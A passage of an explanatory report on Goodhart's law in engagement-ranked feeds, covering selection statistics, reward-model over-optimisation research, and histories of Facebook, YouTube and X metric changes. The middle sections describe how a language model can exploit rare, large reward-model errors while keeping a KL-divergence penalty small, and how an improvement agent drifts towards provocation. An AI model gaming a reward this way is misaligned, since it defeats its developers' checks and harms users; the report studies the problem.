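where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With *s* at 0.05 per cent and the threshold at 1.96 times that, the five or so lucky winners among 200 useless changes will together seem to have raised the metric by 0.58 per cent. If Kuaishou's total for AgentX is a sum of separate test results, some of it is probably inflation of this kind. How much depends on the precision of the tests, which Kuaishou did not publish.

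The formula can't be subtracted from the total because it contains the unknown true effect *a*. One remedy is to estimate how widely true effects vary by using every experiment, including the failures, and then shrink each result accordingly. The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends such a model in a blog post about Airbnb's work, *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*. *Overcoming the winner’s curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, argues that these estimates remove the distortion if the assumptions about the spread of true effects are right. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, makes the same point about regressional error in general, saying "just use Bayes!" and describing it as the easiest of the four kinds to beat.

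The correction may be small for a company with enough users. The confidence interval for YouTube's new reward formula implies noise of about 0.015 per cent around a site-wide gain of 0.05 per cent. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05 per cent, as in the example, the best estimate of the gain falls only to about 0.046 per cent. If their standard deviation is 0.02 per cent, the estimate falls to about 0.03 per cent, so the metric probably rose in either case.

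### When selection does harm

More precise tests don't help if the metric rewards something bad. Let *V* be the extra replies that a change produces through conversations people are glad to have had, and *G* the extra replies it produces through provocation. Server logs count both:

metric = *V* + *G*

goal = *V* − *cG*

The number *c* is the harm done by one provoked reply, measured in good replies. Suppose *V* and *G* are independent and normal, with the same variance and a mean of zero. A high score is then equally likely to come from either source, so a change that scores *m* owes on average *m*/2 to each. Its expected value to users is

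*m*/2 − *c* × *m*/2 = *m*(1 − *c*)/2

If provoked replies are useless but harmless (*c* = 0), users get half of the measured gain, as in the previous example. If a provoked reply does half as much harm as a good reply does good (*c* = 0.5), they get a quarter. At *c* = 1, users gain nothing. At *c* = 1.5, a change that raises replies by 2 per cent is expected to lower the goal by 0.5 per cent, and optimising harder for replies increases the loss.

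However, when *c* is above 1, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated across all candidates before any selection, so selection doesn't cause the negative correlation. A team could discover this at the start by surveying users about a random sample of changes.

A small extension is more worrying for an improvement loop. If *V* has variance *v* and *G* has variance *g*, the expected goal becomes

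*m* × (*v* − *cg*) / (*v* + *g*)

In this example, *c* is 0.5 throughout. In the early rounds, there may be many real improvements to find, so candidates differ mainly in *V*. With *v* = 4 and *g* = 1, users get 70 per cent of the measured gain. Later, when the agent has used up the good ideas, candidates may differ mainly in how much they provoke. With *v* = 1 and *g* = 4, the expected goal falls by 20 per cent of the metric's gain. Only the supply of ideas has changed, not the metric, the harm per provoked reply or the selection rule. A survey from the early rounds would therefore be falsely reassuring about the later ones.

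### Rare but large errors

The errors so far have been normally distributed, so very large ones are extremely rare. A heavy-tailed distribution, whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, produces extreme values much more often. Wealth is a familiar example, because one person may own a thousand times as much as another, a ratio that never occurs in height.

The agent in the earlier example tests changes with a typical true effect of 0.05 per cent. Suppose one in 1,000 of these changes contains a logging bug that raises its measured effect by one percentage point without benefiting users.

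| Candidates tested | Best measured effect, normal noise only | True effect | Best measured effect with the rare fault | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.05% | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 0.09% | 0.26% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 0.11% | 0.73% | 0.05% |

With 10 candidates, the fault almost never turns up. With 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one candidate has it, and the agent always chooses a candidate with the fault, however little that change is worth. The agent's choice after 1,000 tests is then slightly worse for users than its choice after 10, even though the fault is unrelated to the quality of a change. In this example all the faults are the same size, so an agent that tested many thousands of candidates would find several with the fault and start choosing the best of those. With a true heavy tail, by contrast, testing more candidates can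 always turn up a bigger error.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse the general case, in which the metric is the goal plus an error, and study the candidates with the highest scores. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between metric and goal among these top candidates falls towards zero as the cutoff rises, but extremely slowly. When the goal has a maximum and the error follows a power law, a common type of heavy tail, the expected goal first rises with the metric and then drops sharply, back to what a random choice would give. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful.

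When the goal and the metric's error both have power-law tails, an extreme score usually means an exceptionally good candidate if the goal's tail is heavier. The metric then becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest-scoring candidates. If the error's tail is heavier, an extreme score usually comes from an exceptionally large error.

For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one should be. If the metric and the goal have correlation ρ, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even at a correlation of 0.9, which would seem excellent for a feed metric, the limit is almost half of all candidates. Safely choosing the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Because the limit does not apply to normally distributed errors, a team would need to know how its errors are distributed before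 using these figures.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for language models trained to score highly on a reward model, a network that imitates human ratings. If the reward model's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, then as the required score rises, expected quality returns to its original average, so the optimisation brings no improvement.

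They also showed that a common safeguard fails in this case. Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities of each output. Suppose one answer in a million gets an undeserved reward of 1,000. If the model starts giving such answers one time in a thousand, its average reward rises by about one point, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006, because the model behaves as before 99.9 per cent of the time. With larger and rarer errors, the model could get the same gain for a smaller penalty.

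Whether real errors have heavy tails has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one on 16,000 texts written by a language model, and found that the rewards mostly looked normally distributed. One test on random text was ambiguous, and a search for texts with extreme rewards found only modest rewards. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but they don't prove it, and they concern language-model rewards rather than feed metrics.

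#### A simulated feed

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a very simple recommender. Each post is a number, and so is the user's taste, which starts near 0.2 and drifts towards the average of what the user has seen. After each post the user asks for a higher or lower number. The recommender adjusts by a step that shrinks over time, and the only thing to choose is the size ω of that step. Satisfaction over 100 rounds is the sum of

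1 / (0.00001 + (current taste − post)²)

The metric and the goal use the same formula, except that the metric underestimates by a factor of ten how easily the feed changes the user's taste. Over 100,000 random values of ω, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best value of ω for the goal was 0.31, with a goal score of 56,539. The best value of ω for the metric was 0.19, with a metric score of 61,099 but a goal score of only 986.

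In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, a metric that looked good on average picked a recommender that did about 2 per cent as well as the best one. They say the example is not compelling evidence about real systems. The scoring formula also makes large errors likely. A post that matches the user's taste exactly earns 100,000 points, and one that misses by 0.1 earns about 100, so a few near-perfect matches decide the total. Real users' satisfaction is unlikely to be that sensitive to small mismatches. The simulation is still a reason to be cautious about offline metrics, because a new feed can change what people want.

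### Measuring over-optimisation

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed a goal they could measure cheaply at every stage, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on its 100,000 comparisons. They then optimised a language model to score well on a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored it.

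They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

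Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the curve can be calculated by hand. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, 1.00 for the best of 100, 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The decline is slow because each tenfold increase in *n* raises the divergence only a little. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a curve fitted after seeing all the data.

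Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise the score achieved at a given KL distance, so it worked like stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms to interpret the curves. Regressional error alone can't make the gold score fall if the noise is normal and independent, since the expected goal is then a fixed share of the metric. They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher even after the extra length stops helping. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and they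 warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

They also considered collecting new judgements and retraining the proxy during optimisation. If α and β stay the same in every round, splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final reinforcement-learning score. They calculated this gain but did not test it. The calculation also assumes that the new judgements reflect the goal, whereas the gold model in these experiments was a stand-in for people.

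Later work has found the same pattern in other training methods and explained part of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to results from methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, treating GPT-4's judgments as the goal. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

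Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, namely how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *N*, *K*)

where *N* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

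Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the achievable gain slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *N*, which raises the gain by only about 40 per cent. The formula also implies that the permitted distance should grow with log *N*. A shorter distance wastes some of the data, and a longer one lets the model optimise the proxy's mistakes. Feed teams usually have far more data on clicks than on satisfaction. Nobody in this line of work has tested whether a similar law holds for feeds, but if it does, the scarcer satisfaction data would determine how far a feed can safely be optimised.

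### When theory predicts no reversal

If metric and goal are jointly normal and positively correlated across all candidates, the expected goal keeps rising with the metric. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves a version of this that allows the error to depend on the goal. It assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which is sufficient to rule out a reversal but not necessary. In the example with provoked replies and *c* = 0.5, users still get a quarter of the measured gain even though the error has almost twice the variance of the goal.

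Kwa and colleagues proved that the expected goal grows without limit as the metric rises if the goal has no maximum and the error is independent of it and sufficiently light-tailed. If the goal does have a maximum, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results show that exponential errors lead to a plateau rather than a fall. Even heavy-tailed errors are harmless if they are independent of the goal and the goal's tail is heavier.

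Independence is the hardest of these conditions to defend for a feed, where bait may raise the metric precisely because it is bad for people. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as the metric rises. All these theorems also assume a fixed pool of candidates, but in an improvement loop the pool changes as the agent uses up ideas and as users and creators respond to what it launches.

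A team can't detect a reversal from the correlation among its best candidates alone. Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law "benign" when that correlation vanishes while the goal keeps rising. In the example with equal true variance and noise, the correlation between measured and true effects is 0.71 across all candidates and only about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent, but choosing from the top is still right. It is better to check whether average satisfaction is still higher for the top candidates than for those with middling scores.

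## What happened when platforms changed their metrics?

Facebook, YouTube and X have each changed what their feeds optimise, and there is some public record of what followed. People chose the new metrics in all three cases, so the evidence is about feeds run by human engineers, not AI agents.

### Facebook: points for meaningful interaction

Until 2018, Facebook's product managers worked to help people find relevant content, and the ranking took likes, comments and shares into account. All three declined during 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than such interaction, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and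 Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company also had a less publicised aim of reversing the fall in engagement.

The new metric was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff had little more than a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the same documents. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. The experiments measured what keeps people posting, which may differ from what they find meaningful.

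| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (including "angry"), or reshare without text | 5 |
| Very short comment, such as "yes" | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. The reports differ on replies to event invitations, which earned 15 points according to Metz and up to 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz.

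The points did not depend on a comment's content. If ten strangers each wrote a five-word insult, they produced 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, as many as 90 likes earned before any multiplier. The scale also gave the maximum to a reshare with a few words of text, although many users in the survey had put a low value on having their posts reshared.

#### Higher engagement and angrier posts

The change succeeded by Facebook's usual measures. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that reported people were spending more time looking at their News Feeds. The two accounts may refer to different measures or periods. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts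 from distant acquaintances, which supported part of the original idea.

When Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked in November and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative. The researcher found a similar pattern when looking at 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't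 show that negative comments led to more clicks, since an upsetting story could attract both.

Political parties also adapted. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that several European parties had told them they now had to publish more attacks because positive posts and policy posts no longer reached people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. This is an example of adversarial Goodhart's law. The estimate covers only that team's own posts, and a party has reason to blame Facebook for its tone.

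Reshares caused a separate problem. Part of the ranking, called "downstream MSI", predicted whether people further along a chain of reshares would comment on a post or share it again. A post could therefore rise in one user's feed because strangers several steps away were expected to react to it. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares.

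One of Facebook's safeguards also failed in some cases. When Facebook's software judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's ranking score. An average post scored a few hundred, so this pushed it far down the feed. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

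#### The corrections for civic and health content

Facebook first cut back downstream MSI for posts about civic matters and health in spring 2020, after early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. The disclosed note Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* confirms the launch and refers to "proven effects on misinformation". It proposes removing the signal for all posts in countries at risk of violence, because the software that recognised civic content missed much of it there. A one-month test was planned on 4 per cent of users in most of these countries. One group would get the feed without downstream MSI, another would have fast-moving reshares slowed, a third would see fewer posts from far along a reshare chain, and a control group would keep the existing feed.

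In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed to Zuckerberg a wider version of the civic and health change. According to her memo, he was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A material fall in MSI could therefore block a change meant to correct MSI's side effects.

The reaction emojis took longer to fix. Each had counted as five likes since 2017, and Facebook lowered this to four in 2018, with "angry" still worth as much as "love". In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Managers turned down several proposals to give the emojis different values. Further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their posts. In 2020 Facebook cut all the emojis to 1.5 likes, and in September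 it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. It also stopped counting one-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed.

After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the platform did not change. Activity probably held steady because people clicked "angry" only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion times for "like". At four points each, angry reactions contributed about 1.7 billion points a week, a small amount overall but concentrated on some of the worst posts.

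In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines the further changes Facebook made in the following years to show less news and civic content. In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, removed a safeguard by telling its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*.

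#### The company's reply and the strength of the evidence

Facebook defended the 2018 change in a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, arguing that research on well-being had driven the change and that the company had kept refining it. It added that political polarisation in the United States began decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where many people use social media. A spokeswoman, Dani Lever, dismissed the wider reporting as resting on "selected documents that are mischaracterized" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, cited experiments from the 2020 US election as further evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

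These replies mostly answer the charge that Facebook divided whole societies. On the narrower charge that MSI gave extra reach to posts that made people angry, the memo's author concedes that the change made users more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation.

Lever's complaint about selection has some force, because the documents came from one former product manager, Frances Haugen, who chose what to copy. But several newsrooms read them independently, and Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin (2022) released 37 of the files for others to check in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, so the weights are well documented. The press accounts give no figures for how far users' ratings of their feeds fell in 2018, or how much angrier the average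 feed became. Facebook's later decision to cut the weight for "angry" to zero provides better evidence, because the company made a specific change and then measured what people saw, although the reports do not describe the test.

Researchers outside Facebook have found it hard to establish what the new metric caused. One group compared the pages of local US parties on Facebook and Twitter and found that engagement with Republican pages rose in 2018 only on Facebook. The timing fits the new metric, but Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm (Engadget, *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, 2022).

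### YouTube: from clicks to watch time

YouTube used to choose which videos to recommend with the aim of increasing views. When Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, his team was using machine learning to maximise clicks, and views surged, according to Business Insider. But a view counted even if the person left after a few seconds, and video makers exploited this with misleading or suggestive preview thumbnails. WNYC Studios interviewed Goodrow about one group, the "Reply Girls", who gamed the recommendations with irrelevant videos.

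In March 2012, the date Goodrow gave Businessworld, YouTube switched its metric from views to time spent. In a post that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that it would now suggest videos that increased viewing time across the site, including on whatever the person watched next.

Suppose YouTube shows the thumbnails of two videos to 100 people each. The first gets 30 clicks, and people watch for 20 seconds on average, for a total of 10 minutes. The second gets 10 clicks, and people watch for four minutes on average, for a total of 40 minutes. The first video has more views, but the second has more watch time. If the second video's viewers each then watch five minutes of something else, its total rises to 90 minutes.

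YouTube reported that watch time across the site rose immediately and kept rising, with "less clicking, more watching". A company representative told Digital Trends that YouTube had run A/B tests before the change, and that staff had worried users might not come back if the old recommendations continued. Some well-known partners' view counts fell, in some cases because they had been gaming the system.

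The switch probably did reduce one form of gaming, because a misleading thumbnail adds little watch time if people leave at once. YouTube reasoned in its post that people who watch more are "happier with the content they've found", but it offered no survey or other direct measure of happiness. Its evidence of success was a rise in watch time, which the engineers had just set the system to increase.

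Goodrow similarly told Businessworld that people's time is precious, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, the site must be providing more value to them. That is reasonable for someone choosing between two films, but it works less well for someone who wants to fix a tap. A three-minute video that solves the problem gets less watch time than a 12-minute one that delays the answer. Goodrow told WNYC that the new approach was like a shop where customers report how much they liked a camera after buying it. But watch time is more like a record of how long they used the camera, and the shop would still have to ask whether they liked it.

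By 2019 YouTube was working on another metric, "quality watch time", amid criticism that it had failed to curb toxic videos. According to Fortune (2019), it had not yet decided how the metric would work. YouTube has since started asking viewers questions directly as well, and its ranking agents can use the answers when they write a reward.

A survey can identify the 12-minute tap video as a problem, since the viewer can say that it wasted their time. But only some viewers answer surveys, so to use the answers in ranking, a company has to predict how everyone else would have answered. That prediction is another proxy, and it may fail for the kinds of viewers who seldom respond. Since most of the reward formula is unpublished, outsiders can't tell how much the surveys count. Watch time still matters to Google. On an earnings call in October 2025, a Google executive cited "robust watch time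 growth" as a result of the company's recommendation systems, according to PPC Land.

Nearly all of this history comes from YouTube's own staff. They are well placed to know why they dropped views as a metric, and their account of people clicking and then leaving is specific and plausible. They have published much less evidence that others could use to test whether watch time, or its later refinements, made viewers more satisfied.

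### X: friends' posts and reading time

In the feed that X ran in early 2026, a predicted reply raised a post's score, whether friendly or angry. In July Nikita Bier, then head of product, announced "a small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals, the accounts that follow each other. He said the ranking had lacked data on mutuals, so friends appeared less often in the replies, which felt like "a battleground". He said the change was meant to bring friends back and help groups form around shared interests.

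Bier's August post, which blamed the reply predictor for ragebait, responded to a Stanford-led study of X's feed. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that X had given the reply predictor a 15-fold boost for friends' posts the previous month, and that this had reduced ragebait by roughly a factor of ten. This may be the same change as the July tweak, but Bier did not say so.

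The invented posts about home baking show what such a boost could do. Assume that it multiplies the reply part of the score by 15. The loaf, with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, scored 0.15 when a stranger posted it. If a friend posts it, the score is

0.5 × 0.20 + 15 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.85

That beats the stranger's provocation, which still scores 0.17. But if a friend posts the provocation, with its 3 per cent chance of a reply, it scores 2.27. The provocation scored only slightly higher than the loaf when strangers posted both, but it now scores more than two and a half times as high when friends do. The boost would therefore reduce ragebait only if people see fewer provocative posts from friends than from strangers, or argue less with friends, both of which are plausible.

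Some users noticed a difference in July. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, found that 37 per cent of the first 300 posts in his feed came from accounts he follows, up from 27 per cent in April. He thought the feed was much better, and many of the users he quotes agreed, though a few complained that they now saw almost nobody except mutuals. His count covers only one account and does not measure how many of the posts were bait. X had also changed its ranking in other ways that year.

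The claim of a tenfold reduction comes from X itself. Bier did not define ragebait, give the figures before and after, or say whether the number came from an A/B test. The Stanford-led study can't confirm or refute the claim because its data are from September and October 2024. Engadget's reporter wrote that her own feed suggested otherwise, but that is no better as evidence than the praise in July.

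#### The turn to reading time

In October 2026 Elon Musk announced two new models for X's feed. One ranks posts and better predicts how long a user will spend viewing each one. The other works earlier, when X gathers candidate posts, and looks for posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that X's published code already included a prediction of reading time, and that X has not disclosed how much influence this signal now has compared with likes and replies.

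The move resembles YouTube's in 2012. A provocative headline attracts clicks more easily than reading time, and a user can read a thoughtful post to the end without replying to it. The two models may also partly offset each other's weaknesses. Users tend to finish a one-line joke but spend little time on it, while a padded essay may hold them for a while but lose them before the end. A long argument or a story that keeps postponing its point could do well on both measures.

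Musk also posted a chart of the total seconds users spend active on X each day and claimed the figure was growing exponentially. Nobody outside X has verified the numbers, and Tom's Guide notes that the available data do not establish exponential growth. Musk gave no evidence separating the effect of the new models from that of other changes. Even a confirmed rise would leave the same gap in the evidence as YouTube's did, because more time on X is close to what the new models select for.

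### How each company noticed

People at Facebook learned of the divergence from evidence outside the target metric, MSI. The metric was moving as its designers hoped, but user surveys, a publisher's complaint, interviews with political parties and checks for misinformation all pointed to harm.

YouTube's first metric, views, also could not reveal its own flaw. Views were rising while people abandoned the videos they had clicked on. YouTube could record that behaviour too, so a second engagement metric was enough to reveal the problem. But that metric could not have shown whether long viewing sessions left people satisfied. The criticism of toxic videos that preceded "quality watch time" came largely from outside the company.

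The pattern is plausible for X but unconfirmed. Bier said the team was aware of the problem but did not say how it found out. Users had complained publicly about the feed, and the change came before he responded to the Stanford-led study. The team may just as well have found the fault by examining the reply predictor.

Facebook also acted faster on some kinds of outside evidence than on others. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day, and by the end of September it had shifted to a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. By the summer of 2018 users were telling Facebook that their feeds had got worse, and by November researchers had linked negative comments to clicks. But Facebook did not make the change for civic and health content until the spring of 2020, and the angry emoji kept its positive weight until September 2020.

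## Do engagement-ranked feeds match what people value?

Researchers outside the platforms have collected people's feeds, usually through a browser extension, and asked the same people what they value, believe or want to see. Human engineers ran every feed in these studies.

### Nineteen values on X

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study that Bier was answering in August 2026, comes closest to directly comparing feeds with what people value. It studied 715 active US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they care about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension copied their ranked "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow. A language model trained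 on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed.

Epstein and colleagues estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the ranked feed, an effect they call amplification. They then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with how often the followed accounts expressed each value and with how strongly the algorithm amplified it. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.302 for the followed accounts (95 per cent confidence interval 0.284 to 0.320) and −0.150 for amplification (−0.169 to −0.132).

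These correlations are modest. For two of the 19 values picked at random, a standard conversion implies that the followed accounts favour the one that matters more to the user roughly 60 per cent of the time. The algorithm's amplification does so about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The results differed by party and by type of engagement:

| Rank correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
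|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but replied to a more mixed set. Since X gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop: Democrats argue with posts they object to, X's model learns to predict these replies, and X shows them more of those posts. The researchers say this still needs a causal test. Their data cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people over 24 hours. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of these, so the explanation may rest on about 65 replies. Bier, X's former head of product, says X has since changed how its ranking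 treats replies.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, goes further than the paper by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which were the great majority of engagement.

The −0.150 is also easy to over-interpret. Epstein and colleagues appear to estimate one set of amplification figures for all participants. If so, the correlation describes a general tilt in X's ranking, towards values such as obeying rules, security and tradition and away from caring and concern for nature. Democrats could then score lower because their values differ more from that tilt, even if X ranked posts the same way for everyone. People might also want a feed that neglects their deepest values. A nurse who puts caring first in life, for example, may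 open X to read about football.

Participants didn't seem to notice the full extent of the mismatch. The values they thought the algorithm promoted correlated slightly positively with their own, at 0.031 for Democrats and 0.162 for Republicans. A company that relied on user complaints to measure the mismatch would probably underestimate it.

### Asking about each tweet

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranked feed by asking people about the posts themselves. They recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

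Participants rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. They answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no", scored as 1, 0 and −1. The standard deviation on that scale cannot exceed 1, so the overall gain is equivalent to at most six in 100 answers moving up one step, and the political loss to at most 18 in 100 moving down one step.

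Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform compared with a chronological one. But the ranked feed did only about as well as the chronological one at showing people what they said they wanted, and it did worse on politics.

The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, on the theory that good moods bring people back. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets' content.

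Milli and colleagues then built a third feed by taking the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it left readers happier. But it was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so people apparently minded abuse of their own side more.

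The experiment provides little evidence about how such a feed would work at full scale. A platform can choose from thousands of posts, whereas Milli and colleagues had 20 per person, about half of them already selected for engagement. Civil posts from the other side may have been rare in that pool. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey.

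### Switching the ranking on and off

Both studies compare feeds at one moment. Two large experiments instead followed people for weeks after randomly assigning them to a ranked or a chronological feed, but they mostly measured political attitudes rather than satisfaction.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid US users of X to stay on either the ranked feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished the study. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

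People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of engagement with X than those who stayed. Their views on policy and current events also moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no statistically significant effect on engagement or attitudes. Party identification and hostility between parties didn't change with a switch in either direction.

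The asymmetry may come from whom people follow. Users who turned the algorithm on began following more of the conservative activists whose posts it promoted, while those who turned it off kept following the same accounts and so still saw much of the same content. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that Gauthier and colleagues couldn't measure, and only about 1,200 participants had started on one.

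Of the experiment's measures, general life satisfaction came closest to the goal of a feed, and the experiment found no significant effect on it. That measure is too broad to show whether people liked what they saw, because someone can find a feed tiresome without becoming less satisfied with life.

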